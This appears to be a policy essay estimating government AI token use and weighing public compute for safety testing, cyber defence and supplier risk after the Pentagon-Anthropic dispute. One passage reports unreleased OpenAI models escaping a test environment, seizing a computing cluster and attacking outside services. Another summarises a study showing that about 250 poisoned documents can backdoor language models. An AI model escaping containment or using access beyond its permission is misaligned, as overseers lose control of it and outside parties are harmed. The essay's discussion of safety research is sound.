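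The Pentagon's chatbot platform, GenAI.mil, gained users quickly, but the average user sent few prompts in its first months. DefenseScoop (2026) reported that the Department of Defense had 80,000 AI users in December 2025, when the platform opened, and that 1.5 million people were using the platform by June. More than 2 million used it in a single week in September (Graham, 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*). By May, it had processed more than 57 million prompts for 1.3 million users (CDO Magazine, 2026, *Pentagon Expands GenAI.mil as AI Adoption Accelerates Across Military Operations*), which is about 44 prompts per person over roughly five months, or about two a week.

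If each of those 57 million prompts had cost 4.6 cents, like the civil servant's 6,000-word summary, the total would have been $2.6 million. Anthropic takes in that much about every 20 minutes at its third-quarter rate.

The army has had the opposite problem, with staff using more AI than it had budgeted for. It offered them unlimited tokens in May 2026, used up its pool by mid-June and then brought back limits (Hale, 2026, *US Army forced to reinstate limits on AI token usage*). Weisberger (2026), in *U.S. Army finds out unlimited isn’t*, puts the pool at 100 million tokens for a year. That can hardly be right. The 6,000-word summary uses about 11,000 tokens, so the whole pool would have covered only about 9,000 such summaries and had a list price of around $400. Either the figure is missing some zeros or the "tokens" were a supplier's own billing units. The episode still shows that the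 army meters its use.

### From dollars to tokens

Government's share of spending on tokens is a starting point for estimating its share of tokens used. If a quarter of federal AI obligations pays for tokens, which seems generous given the suppliers, the federal government spends about $700 million a year on them. That equals 1 per cent of Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter rate, and Anthropic is only one of several large sellers. The sum Anthropic gave in its dispute with the government suggests a share of 1 to 5 per cent. Some of the company's revenue comes from abroad, so the federal share of its US sales would be higher. The contract figures also leave out state and local governments, which produce about 70 per cent of government's value added. Most plausible values for government's share of spending fall between 1 and 4 per cent, and 2 per cent is a fair middle guess.

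The next step is to correct for discounts. Suppose buyers spend $100 on tokens, of which governments spend $2. If a dollar buys one unit of tokens at the normal price, private buyers get 98 units. At half price, governments get 4 units for their $2, or 3.9 per cent of the 102 units bought.

If governments account for a share *s* of spending and pay a fraction *p* of what others pay per token, their share of tokens is (*s*/*p*) ÷ (*s*/*p* + 1 − *s*). The table also divides each result by government's share of US value added (11.3 per cent) and by its consumption and investment (17.1 per cent).

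| Share of dollars | Price paid, compared with others | Share of tokens | Ratio to value added | Ratio to consumption and investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | half | 2.0% | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 2% | the same | 2.0% | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 2% | half | 3.9% | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| 4% | half | 7.7% | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| 2% | one-hundredth | 67% | 5.9 | 3.9 |

*GSA unveils new, token-based OneGov discount with OpenAI* (Robles, 2026) describes a deal under which half price is a realistic figure for OpenAI's models. Large private customers also negotiate discounts. If they pay 20 per cent below list price on average, a 2 per cent government share of spending corresponds to 3.2 per cent of tokens, rather than the 3.9 per cent it would be if private customers paid list price.

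The last row of the table can't be right, since governments plainly do not use two-thirds of America's tokens. But the discounts in the flat-fee deals were far deeper than 99 per cent. If an agency paid $1 for a year of Claude and its 50,000 employees each made ten requests every working day, all like the 6,000-word summary, the tokens would have cost about $5.8 million at list price. The spending records would look the same for an agency that paid $1 and never logged in, so spending cannot be used to measure use while such deals last.

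Counting people avoids the price problem. Suppose software work takes 60 per cent of all tokens and public bodies do 4 per cent of it. If they also use 13 per cent of the remaining tokens, in line with their share of frequent users, their total share would be 7.6 per cent. It would be about 4 per cent if public employees used half as many tokens as private employees doing the same kind of work. The figures for software are guesses, but the result is not very sensitive to them. If software took 80 per cent of tokens, the 7.6 per cent would fall to 5.8.

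Both methods therefore put government's share of tokens between 2 and 8 per cent, which gives a share ratio between 0.1 and 0.7. At 4 per cent, the ratio is about 0.2 measured against consumption and investment and 0.35 against value added. This is similar to the ratio of 0.1 to 0.3 for ownership of AI chips worldwide, so governments do not seem to make up for owning so few chips by renting or buying AI capacity. The estimate misses agencies that run open models on their own machines, some of them secret, because those agencies buy no tokens. Only a great deal of such use would bring the ratio up to 1.

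The most useful disclosure would be the percentage of each large model company's tokens that goes to public bodies, including those that buy through clouds, contractors and shared platforms such as USAi. Stocker wants companies to report their token use alongside revenue and labour costs, and agencies could report theirs too. GSA is in a good position to start, since USAi already counts the tokens in each request and the newer discount deals bill by the token. Monthly totals by agency would show how much agencies use regardless of what they paid, but calculating their share would also require a national total.

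## The case for publicly funded compute for AI safety research and testing

AI safety research aims to stop AI systems from causing serious harm, whether people misuse them or the systems act against their developers' intentions. The usual case for public funding is that a safer model benefits everyone, so its developer has too little reason to pay for the research. Supporters of public compute add that outside testers should not depend on the companies they test, and that only those companies have enough chips for some experiments.

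### Why companies spend too little on safety

Suppose a company finds a reliable way to detect when a model is deceiving its users. Once the company publishes the method, its competitors can copy it. If the method prevents an accident, most of the people it protects will not be the company's customers. The company pays the whole cost but gets only a small part of the benefit. Economists call this a public good and expect markets to supply too little of it.

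The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, applied this reasoning to AI in its foreword to *The Launch Sequence*, a 2025 collection of project proposals. IFP accepted that leading companies have some incentive to prevent misuse of their models, but warned that the risks to the public could far exceed that incentive. It estimated that technical research on misuse and misalignment (models pursuing aims their developers did not intend) made up about 2 per cent of AI papers and received roughly $100 million a year.

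That estimate is out of date, since the British government alone promised more than $100 million in October 2026. A low total also doesn't prove that extra money would buy good research. Some kinds of safety are already profitable. As Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023) point out in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, few people would buy a self-driving car they thought unsafe. The case for public funding is strongest where the harm falls on third parties and is too large for any company to compensate, such as an epidemic that a model helped someone to start.

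Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models for the government, said existing methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

Governments, like companies, are tempted to let someone else pay for safety research. Research that Britain funds also protects Americans, so each country has some reason to wait for another to pay. Public funding may therefore be too low even in countries that accept the case for it.

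### Why testers want their own machines

A company that tests its own model also wants to sell it, and outsiders often see only what it chooses to publish. IFP gives an example in its August 2026 report on the automation of AI research. In July, unreleased OpenAI models worked together to break out of a closed test environment, took over one of the company's computing clusters and attacked outside services, including the model-sharing site Hugging Face. According to IFP, neither of the two state laws that cover such models, California's and New York's, would have required OpenAI to disclose this kind of incident.

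Testers who use a company's computers have to ask the company for more time, and it may be able to see what they are testing. The British science ministry, DSIT, cited independence as a reason to guarantee AISI access to public machines. Its *UK Compute Roadmap* (2025) says the institute's role "requires it to operate independently, flexibly, and at scale", with reliable compute in "trusted environments".

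Chips provide only part of that independence. The most capable models are kept on their developers' servers, and a tester with 10,000 chips still can't look inside one unless the company agrees. Researchers with their own chips can do as they like with open models, whose weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) anyone can download. IFP estimates that Chinese and open models are about eight months behind the frontier, so research on open models will usually come too late to catch a new danger in the leading models before their release.

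A public tester may also be independent of companies but not of ministers. Computer Weekly reported that AISI is to become part of the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet. That could give its warnings more weight but make it harder for the institute to publish an unfavourable result about a company the government is courting.

### What the compute is for

Much of a safety institute's work is evaluation, in which testers give a model tasks and score the results. Suppose an evaluation has 500 tasks, the model attempts each one ten times, and each attempt uses 900,000 input tokens and 100,000 output tokens. At Claude Sonnet 5.5's list prices, an attempt costs $2.80 and the whole evaluation costs $14,000. If each attempt used a hundred times as many tokens, the evaluation would cost $1.4 million. Testing therefore gets more expensive as models take on longer jobs, but an institute can pay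 for it by the token and doesn't need a supercomputer.

Studying a model's internals means recording what happens inside it as it works, for example to find out whether it represents a statement as false while presenting it as true. Researchers need the model's weights and chips to run them on. A model with a trillion weights fills about a terabyte of memory at 8 bits per weight. An H100 chip has 80 gigabytes, so the model needs at least 13 H100s, or in practice two servers of eight. IFP puts the price of one advanced server as high as several hundred thousand dollars, which is a lot for a university group but very little for a government.

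Retraining uses far more compute. To test whether a safety method works, researchers may have to train one model with it and another without it, then repeat the comparison at several sizes. AISI used Isambard-AI, a public supercomputer in Bristol, to study data poisoning with Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, according to the University of Bristol's *UK Sovereign AI*. In data poisoning, an attacker slips harmful text into a model's training data to give it a hidden flaw. The team found that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to do this in models of up to 13 billion parameters, however much clean text was in the training data. Many people had assumed that an attacker would need to control a certain percentage of the data, and a test on one small model could not have disproved this.

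By a common rule of thumb, training takes six calculations per parameter for each token, and a 13-billion-parameter model would typically be trained on 260 billion tokens. One H100 chip running at 40 per cent of its top speed would take about 600 days to train it. Isambard-AI has 5,448 comparable chips and could train the model in under three hours, or thirty versions of it in a little over three days. But the largest models of 2025 took something like 25,000 times as much computation, which would occupy the whole machine for more than seven years.

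Publicly funded computers can already support many experiments on small models, but only AI companies can repeat them at full scale. How much that matters depends on whether results from small models carry over to large ones. Nobody can know this about a new method without testing it on a large model at least once.

Institutes may also want compute to run AI agents as researchers. IFP cites an Anthropic experiment on an open problem in AI safety. Anthropic's models improved performance by 97 per cent, compared with 23 per cent for two human researchers who had a similar amount of time, five to seven days. The comparison group was very small, and Anthropic sells the models it tested. But if the result holds more widely, an institute could use extra funding to do more research without hiring many more people. It would need chips both for the agents and for the experiments they design. People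 disagree about whether staff are now scarcer than chips.

### What the British and American institutes have

AISI grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce of 2023. The UK government promised the taskforce priority access to Isambard-AI and to Dawn, a Cambridge machine with more than 1,000 Intel chips. These were the first machines in the AI Research Resource, Britain's pool of public AI compute. DSIT's roadmap later gave AISI a dedicated track in that pool and let it allocate its own capacity. The guarantee does not specify an amount of compute.

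The institute's annual budget was about £66 million in 2025. In October 2026 the government announced another £120 million for it in HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), without saying how many years the money covers. If it covers three, it adds £40 million a year. The institute also runs the Alignment Project, which funds outside research on making AI systems do what people intend. The fund opened in 2025 with about £15 million from public and private backers, and offers grants of up to £1 million and cloud computing from Amazon.

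The American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the Department of Commerce, is much smaller. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) says Britain has given AISI roughly ten times as much funding. If that compares yearly budgets, CAISI had about $9 million a year. Most of the leading developers are American, so the United States has the most to test but one of the smaller budgets for testing.

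### What 1 per cent of world AI compute would mean

No institute has close to 1 per cent of the world's AI compute, but that share is a useful reference point for claims about scale. Epoch AI estimates that 20 million H100-equivalents had been sold by the end of 2025, so 1 per cent is 200,000. xAI's Colossus was about that size in March 2025 and cost $7 billion, or $35,000 per chip. Renting the same capacity at an assumed $2 per chip per hour would cost $3.5 billion a year.

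DSIT put the AI Research Resource's capacity at 21 "AI exaFLOPS" in 2025. That unit is normally based on a chip's highest advertised speed, which is just under 0.004 exaFLOPS for an H100. On that basis, the whole resource was equal to about 5,300 H100s, and AISI shares it with universities, companies and other public bodies.

| | H100-equivalents | Share of world AI compute at end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
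| 1 per cent of world AI compute | 200,000 | 1% |
| AI Research Resource as planned for 2030 | 106,000 | 0.5% |
| AI Research Resource in 2025 | 5,300 | 0.03% |
| AISI's extra £120 million, if it all went on chips | 4,600 | 0.02% |
| IFP's proposed yearly budget for CAISI, if it all went on chips | 2,400 | 0.01% |

The last two rows use Colossus's price per chip and the exchange rate in Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, which gives £120 million as $161 million. Both rows give upper limits, since the institutes must also pay for staff and electricity.

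One per cent of world AI compute is 38 times the entire British resource. If AISI had a tenth of that resource, the gap would be almost 400-fold. The 420 exaFLOPS planned for 2030 will be a smaller share of the world total then than it would be today. If world compute triples in 2026, as Epoch AI expects, 1 per cent of it will be about 600,000 H100-equivalents. DSIT's budget of a little over £1 billion for the expansion works out at about £10,000 per H100-equivalent, well under half of what Colossus cost per H100-equivalent, so the plan depends on chips getting much cheaper.

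Evaluations and work on open models need far fewer than 200,000 chips, so the comparison doesn't show that a safety institute needs that many. A cluster of that size would make sense mainly for experiments close to the scale at which companies train. It would not be excessive for those experiments, since Epoch estimated that OpenAI alone used about eight times as many chips at the end of 2025.

### Proposals for more public money

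Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI argue that governments should avoid heavy regulation for now and quickly build the ability to regulate well later. They assume that AI might bring a change at least as large as the Industrial Revolution within ten years, that its capabilities, benefits and risks are deeply uncertain, that such a technology will need some government oversight, and that the necessary institutions will take years to build.

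Winter and Bullock conclude that cost should matter very little. In a passage Jack Clark quotes in his newsletter, *Import AI 456*, they call for "an extraordinary amount of money, effort, and political capital" to keep governments' options open. They argue that even a measure with a 95 per cent chance of wasting money would be worth its cost, because a 5 per cent chance of improving such a transition is so valuable.

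By this reasoning, a $7 billion cluster with a 5 per cent chance of helping would have to produce at least $140 billion of benefit if it did help. That is less than 0.5 per cent of one year's US output, so anyone who accepts the four assumptions should consider that threshold low. But many other projects would also meet it, so a government can't use the argument to decide whether to buy chips, hire testers or stockpile vaccines. It still has to choose, because officials' time and political support are limited even when money is not.

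Winter and Bullock limit their claim to realistic measures that seem likely to do more good than harm. Most of the disagreement about compute is over whether a purchase meets that condition. Winter and Bullock do not propose a public cluster. They want a legal footing and funding for CAISI from Congress, higher pay for government specialists, and subsidies for independent testers such as METR and Apollo Research. All of these would need some compute, though the state would not have to own it.

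Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, agrees with all their recommendations. His one reservation is about their assurance that the powers they propose are not easily abused, since a determined government can stretch a power well beyond what its drafters imagined. A government that bought 200,000 chips for safety research could also later use them to train its own model.

IFP's August 2026 report responds to a July letter in which more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development. IFP finds good evidence that AI research is becoming more automated, but is much less sure how much this will speed up progress or how dangerous it will be. It therefore looks for measures that would be worth having even if the risks turn out to be small.

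One proposal is a budget of at least $84 million a year for CAISI, roughly equal to AISI's 2025 funding. IFP had earlier proposed the same sum, with a staff of 184. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to President Trump, has suggested $50 million to $100 million, so the idea also has support on the right. IFP also wants CAISI to place staff inside AI companies and sign contracts with them for priority safety work, including compute subsidies for the companies' alignment teams.

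Other recommendations concern verification, which means checking how someone else uses their AI chips without seeing their secrets. Countries or companies might need this before they would trust each other to limit dangerous work. IFP says that, by some optimistic measures, barely 50 people in the world work on verification. Hardware is a major bottleneck because researchers have to tamper with real machines and try to break them. A rack-scale system can cost more than $3 million, and an ideal cluster for prototypes might cost tens of millions.

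Verification is probably the clearest case for outside funding of safety hardware, because it has few customers until somebody signs an agreement. But IFP wants a consortium of government, industry and charities to arrange donations of hardware from AI and cloud companies, rather than have taxpayers buy most of it. Two federal research funders, DARPA and the National Science Foundation, would pay for research programmes. For a later competition, IFP suggests clusters of less than a megawatt, enough for several hundred H100s.

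IFP also suggests a way for the government to increase compute for safety without buying any. If automated AI research crossed an agreed danger threshold, the government would give companies incentives to move chips and staff from that research to safety work or to serving customers. This could shift far more compute than any public budget could buy, but the work would stay inside the companies and so would not meet the demand for independence.

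### Access and credits from companies

One objection to public funding is that companies already help. AISI tests leading models before release, and Anthropic worked with it on the poisoning study. OpenAI and Anthropic have also promised up to £200 million in model credits to Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab, according to HM Treasury. The government is putting £100 million into the lab.

Those credits may well save the lab from buying tokens, and a government should accept them. But they are less useful for safety research on the models themselves, because credits normally buy a model's output and most work on a model's internals requires its weights. If the £200 million is calculated at list price, the credits may also cost the companies much less than that.

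The main problem for testers is dependence on the companies they test. An institute that relied on a company's free credits would have a reason to stay on good terms with it, even if nobody mentioned the connection. The institute could pay for its own tokens at modest cost, as the $14,000 example suggests, but the company would still control access to the model. A legal right to test would therefore do more for the institute's independence than a cluster would.

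### Safety research that speeds up AI

Another objection is that safety research can make AI more capable. Researchers developed reinforcement learning from human feedback partly to make AI follow human wishes. In this method, people rate a model's answers and the model is trained to give the kind they prefer. The method also helped turn language models into products that hundreds of millions of people wanted to use. Research on how models work internally could likewise show developers how to make models more efficient.

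IFP treats some of this as a benefit. It argues that reducing the risks may be necessary for rapid progress to continue, and that safety research could allow more automation of AI research. People who want AI development to slow down will see the same effect as a drawback. The objection applies much less to verification hardware or tests for dangerous abilities than to new training methods, because such hardware and tests do little to improve a product. A public funder could favour them, or make researchers show why a project would help safety more than capability.

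AI research agents complicate the case for publicly funded compute. An agent that can design and run safety experiments can probably also design and run capability experiments, and a company with a hundred times as many chips would get more out of it than a public institute would.

### Cheaper compute and the safety tax

The last objection is that cheaper compute may make AI less safe. A developer that gets cheap chips can use them to build a more powerful AI system as well as to work on safety. Jensen and colleagues examine this choice in a formal model of competing developers. Their "safety tax" is the extra cost of building a safe system instead of an equally capable unsafe one.

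Each developer buys compute at a price *r* and divides it between performance, *X*ₚ, and safety, *X*ₛ. Two equations turn compute into results:

*p* = *B* · *X*ₚ^β

*s* = *A* · *X*ₛ^α · *p*^(−θ)

Here *p* is the system's performance and *s* is the odds that the developer does not cause a disaster, so *s* = 9 means a 90 per cent chance of safety. *A* and *B* measure how productive safety work and performance work are, while α and β determine how quickly each responds to more compute. The parameter θ determines how much harder a system is to make safe as it becomes more capable.

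A developer's chance of winning the race is its share of everyone's total performance. The winner gets a prize worth 1 unless there is a disaster, in which case every developer suffers a loss. In the basic version, any developer can cause a disaster, so the chance of avoiding one is the product of each developer's chance of being safe. Each developer chooses *X*ₚ and *X*ₛ to maximise its own expected payoff after paying for compute, and Jensen and colleagues calculate the resulting equilibrium numerically.

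If a developer doubles its compute for both safety and capability, the extra safety work multiplies *s* by 2^α, but the more capable system is harder to make safe, which multiplies *s* by 2^(−θβ). The net effect is 2^(α − θβ), so safety improves only if α is greater than θβ. For identical developers, Jensen and colleagues find that more expensive compute raises safety if and only if θ > α/β, so cheaper compute improves safety only when θ is below α/β.

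In the main example, α and β are both 0.5, so doubling both kinds of compute makes the world safer if θ is below 1 and more dangerous if θ is above 1. If θ is 0.5, the doubling raises the odds of safety from 9 to about 10.7, or from a probability of 90 per cent to 91.5 per cent. If θ is 1.5, the odds fall to about 7.6, or a probability of 88 per cent.

The model is stronger evidence that the objection could be right than that it is right. Nobody knows the real value of θ, and the model treats compute as the only input, assumes that no developers enter or leave the race, and assumes that safety grows smoothly with compute. Jensen and colleagues cite evidence for that last assumption from only some benchmarks.

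A subsidy that pays only for safety work, by contrast, raises *X*ₛ and leaves *X*ₚ unchanged. Doubling *X*ₛ in the same example raises the odds from 9 to about 12.7, a probability of almost 93 per cent, whatever the value of θ. This follows from the equation for *s* as long as developers do not change their other choices. *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, Jensen's plain-language summary of the work, also suggests that conditional discounts, such as one for developers who pass a safety audit, would probably work much better than general price changes.

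However, developers may respond to a safety subsidy by moving their own compute to other work. Suppose a company already uses 1,000 chips for safety and the government gives it another 500 for the same purpose. The company could move 500 of its own chips to improving performance and still report 1,000 on safety. The subsidy would then have paid for a more capable model. IFP's proposed compute subsidies for company alignment teams carry this risk unless the contract stops the company from cutting its own safety spending.

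Subsidising a safety-minded developer in the race can also backfire. In the model, a small subsidy to a single developer may push its competitors to take more risks to catch up. A large enough subsidy brings the chance of disaster close to zero, because competitors can no longer keep up and the developer can concentrate on safety. The $84 million that IFP wants for CAISI would be far too small to give any frontier company a decisive lead.

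Public institutes and universities avoid most of these problems, since they have no commercial model to speed up. The methods they publish raise *A*, the model's term for the productivity of everyone's safety work. Companies might still respond by doing less safety work themselves, or by racing harder because greater safety makes winning more likely to be worthwhile.

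## The case for government AI capacity for defence and cybersecurity

The Pentagon accounts for almost 99 per cent of the potential value of US federal AI contracts, so security is already the main purpose of federal AI purchases. Advocates of more government AI capacity for security argue that attackers are using AI against public systems, that a few suppliers could leave the state without AI when it needs it, and that a government slow to use AI will be unable to govern people who use it well. These concerns call for different purchases, and some of the best remedies don't involve buying AI.

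### Keeping up with attackers

Tax offices, hospitals and power grids run on software with undiscovered flaws. Defenders have to find and repair all the serious ones, because an attacker needs only one usable flaw. If AI makes flaws easy for attackers to find, defenders have to search at least as fast. That takes a lot of inference, because a model has to read large amounts of code and reread it whenever it changes.

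Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026 (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). Organisations in several sectors had reported incidents. AI let attackers work faster, hit more targets and spend less. They often used cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. David Chismon, one of the agency's technology chiefs, expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term, because automated defences are not yet mature enough to rely on.

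A week later the NCSC published a stronger warning, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* reported that two AI models had solved the hardest hacking test built by AISI, the British safety institute. The testers had not planted a flaw for the models to find.

Bulk searching could cost an agency roughly $780,000 a year. Suppose the agency runs 10 million lines of its own code, or about 100 million tokens. Reading it once costs $200 at Claude Sonnet 5.5's list price. A thorough search might go over the code fifty times and write one token for every ten it reads, which would cost $15,000 per search if done weekly. If all 441 federal agencies did the same, the total would be about $340 million a year, or half of a generous estimate of what the federal government now spends on tokens. Agencies could save much of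 this by searching only the code that has changed, and they can leave most commercial software to the companies that sell it.

Finding a flaw is only half of the job, and faster searching helps little if repairs are slow. Suppose attackers take *A* days on average to find a particular flaw, defenders take *D* days, and a repair takes another *R* days. If each side's chance of finding the flaw is the same every day, the chance that defenders repair it before attackers find it is:

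*A* / (*A* + *D*) · e^(−*R*/*A*)

The first part is the chance that defenders find the flaw before attackers do, and the second is the chance that attackers don't find it during the repair.

| Defenders' average search | Repair | Chance of repair in time if attackers take 30 days | Chance if attackers take 10 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 30 days | 18% | 1% |
| 15 days | 30 days | 25% | 2% |
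| 30 days | 3 days | 45% | 19% |
| 15 days | 3 days | 60% | 30% |

If attackers take an average of 30 days to find a flaw, halving the defenders' search time raises their chance of fixing it first from 18 to 25 per cent, while cutting the repair time to three days raises it to 45 per cent. Even defenders who found the flaw instantly would have only a 37 per cent chance if the repair took a month. These numbers are invented, but slow repairs do limit the benefit of faster searches for any agency that takes weeks to test a fix on an old system and get permission to install it. AI can help to write and test fixes, so using some inference for this would shorten repairs too.

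When a flaw is already public, defenders don't need to find it, so only the repair time matters. This seems to be true of most current attacks. The NCSC said none of the weaknesses attackers were exploiting were new, and that good security practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen. It also found the attacks easy to detect, though future tools may be stealthier. In November, in *Cyber chief*, the agency blamed "tech on the cheap" for leaving British organisations exposed and called for urgent investment in resilience.

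On this evidence, a council with unpatched servers should spend any extra money on patching them, and would gain almost nothing from a supercomputer. However, the finding covers attacks in autumn 2026, many of which used models well behind the best. If open models trail the frontier by about eight months, as IFP estimates, attackers will be able to download something like today's best models by summer 2027. Defenders who already have access to frontier models can use those months to find flaws that good practice alone would miss.

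Companies have started to give some defenders access to strong AI models. In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected organisations a restricted model, Claude Mythos Preview, to secure their own software through Project Glasswing. OpenAI made an offer to public-sector defenders in September. Such programmes can give an agency a strong model without the government buying chips, but the company decides who gets access and for how long. An agency would also need engineers to act on what the model finds.

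Most of this work requires people and tokens, the units in which AI model use is sold. An agency could usually buy tokens as it needs them, but they may be scarce when a serious flaw becomes public and every defender wants the same models in the same week. Reserved capacity, a contract guaranteeing the buyer a set amount of computing or model use, would help then. The case for government-owned machines is strongest for code too secret to send to a commercial data centre.

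### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

A government that depends on one AI supplier can lose access through a dispute, an outage or a shortage. The best-documented such dispute is the Pentagon's break with Anthropic in 2026, although the Pentagon itself ended the relationship.

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The military used Claude to analyse intelligence through Maven, a system supplied by the software company Palantir. Anthropic's terms ruled out lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

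Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) summarises the appeals court's opinion, which gives the dates of the break between Anthropic and the Pentagon. In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to put "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On 24 February he met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave the company three days to accept. Anthropic refused on 26 February. On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that Claude was a supply-chain risk, and on 6 March the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered its removal within 180 days.

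Hegseth designated Anthropic under two laws, so the company had to sue in two courts. Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco suspended one designation on 26 March, according to Anthropic's (2026) brief to the appeals court in Washington. Lin said the government could choose not to use Anthropic's products but seemed to be punishing the company for its public criticism, the German broadcaster DW reported. The Washington court declined on 8 April to pause the other designation. Anthropic was then shut out of Pentagon contracts but could still work with other agencies, and defence contractors could still use Claude outside their Pentagon work, according to MeriTalk.

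Both courts later confirmed their early positions. In August Lin struck down the designation before her as unlawful retaliation and blocked President Trump's government-wide ban. On 25 September the Washington court upheld the other designation by two to one, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas, for the majority, accepted Hegseth's concern that "overly constrained AI models" might shut down unexpectedly and cause military operations to fail. Anthropic denied that its limits endangered anyone and said AI was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons.

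On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. In November, Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court probably would, since it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said on 10 September that the department had moved about 90 per cent of its classified work off Claude, Vincent (2026) reports in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*. By 5 October the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's tools altogether, according to BBC News Mundo's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026). The switch took about seven months, roughly a month longer than the order allowed.

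Officials and suppliers say the switch went smoothly. Michael said users of Maven liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" and found xAI's Grok much faster. Shyam Sankar, Palantir's technology chief, said the change had no operational impact, according to *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI* (Stan, 2026). Both men had a stake in a smooth handover, and no one has published an independent test of the work before and after the switch.

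The Pentagon chose when to stop using Claude and set its own deadline, and Claude apparently kept working during the seven months in between. A supplier that went bankrupt or withdrew its model overnight would not have given the Pentagon that time.

### What would protect a government from losing its supplier

Owning the computers would not have settled the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. The two sides disagreed about what the military could do with Claude, and the government would have needed Anthropic's consent to run Claude on its own chips, however many it had. It could have run an open model under its own rules, but would have had to accept weaker performance. That might be good enough in a serious emergency, and no supplier can take away an open model that a government keeps installed and tested on its own machines.

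Michael instead said that the Pentagon had made a mistake by relying on only one model, regardless of its dispute with Anthropic, because any supplier might fall behind its rivals. The department now wants to use several models.

Switching AI suppliers is harder on classified networks, which are separate from the public internet, because the new supplier has to make its model available inside them and meet stricter security rules. In June the Pentagon was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI to replace Claude on classified systems, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). By September users of Maven had both ChatGPT and Grok. An agreement with a second company is only useful in a crisis if its model is already approved, installed and connected to the systems that people use, because that work takes months.

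Using several suppliers protects an agency well against outages. If one service is down 1 per cent of the time, its users lose about 88 hours a year. If an agency can switch between two such services that fail independently, it will be without both for less than an hour a year. But two model companies may rent from the same cloud. If a shared fault takes both down for just 0.2 per cent of the time, the agency will be without both for about 18 hours a year. It should therefore ask where each supplier's models run as well as who makes them.

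In a shortage, every supplier may run short at once, so a government needs guaranteed priority access or its own machines. White House officials have reportedly worried about scarce model capacity. At $2 per chip per hour, a standing reserve of 1,000 chips would cost $17.5 million a year, whether or not anyone used them. The reserve would also need a model to run, which a contract for chips alone would not provide. A reservation with a model company covers both the chips and the model, but only for as long as the company honours it.

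Contract terms are probably the cheapest protection. For example, an agency could require a supplier to keep a model running for a year after either side ends the agreement, and to help move the work elsewhere. Such terms cost far less than a data centre, but they do not help if the supplier goes bankrupt.

Governments can also deter suppliers. A bipartisan group of 17 former officials warned that the September ruling would "threaten all defense contractors" (Vincent, 2026, *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision*). If AI companies come to think they could lose their other military customers over a disagreement about terms, some may decide not to sell to the Pentagon at all. A department that wants several suppliers therefore has a good reason to let companies refuse its terms without losing those customers. The Pentagon counters that it cannot depend on a supplier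 with a veto over lawful operations, and that having more such suppliers would not solve the problem.

### Falling behind the people a government has to govern

The broadest argument is that governments may need AI capacity to keep their power to govern. If companies, lobbyists and criminals do far more with AI while agencies work much as before, agencies may become unable to enforce existing laws. Regulators might not understand the systems they are supposed to inspect, and legislatures might depend on the companies they oversee to explain their own products.

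Supporters of faster adoption argue that waiting is less cautious than it looks, because it could end badly in two ways. In one, agencies become too weak to respond to an emergency such as an engineered epidemic, and AI companies in effect regulate themselves. In the other, government delays for years and then adopts AI in a rush after a crisis or a change of leadership. Agencies would have few experts, little time for testing and a poor bargaining position. The models would by then be more powerful, and mistakes in adopting them would be more dangerous.

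These supporters expect government to fall further behind business in using AI. Public bodies struggle to hire technical staff, keep much of their data in old systems and have slow purchasing rules. An official who tries something new risks blame if it fails and gets little credit if it works. Businesses that use AI well can put the profits and experience into using it better. As evidence that government is already behind, supporters have cited job adverts showing that private employers were about four times as likely as public ones to be recruiting for AI work.

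Gallup's survey is less alarming. Public employees were about as likely as private ones to use AI at work, though they used it less often. Many officials therefore have a chatbot but little other access to AI.

One official told Vincent that work that took four hours on government systems took 20 minutes at home with a personal Claude subscription. The Pentagon's GenAI.mil had no API access, so the official could not build agents on it or use it inside an inbox. The estimate comes from one anonymous person, but more chips would not fix the lack of API access. The Pentagon could give that official a much better tool with the computing capacity it already buys.

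Token costs are also a small obstacle in much civilian work. Suppose companies and campaigners use AI to send a regulator 100,000 comments on a proposed rule, each 450 words long. A model could read them all for about $120. The regulator would still need staff who can tell whether the model has missed an important objection, and lawyers to defend the final rule in court.

Faster adoption also has risks besides the risk that a more capable state would abuse its power. An agency that relies on a company's model may find it harder to regulate that company. Whoever configures the model could influence thousands of decisions without anyone noticing. If one country rushes to adopt AI in its military, other countries could rush too.

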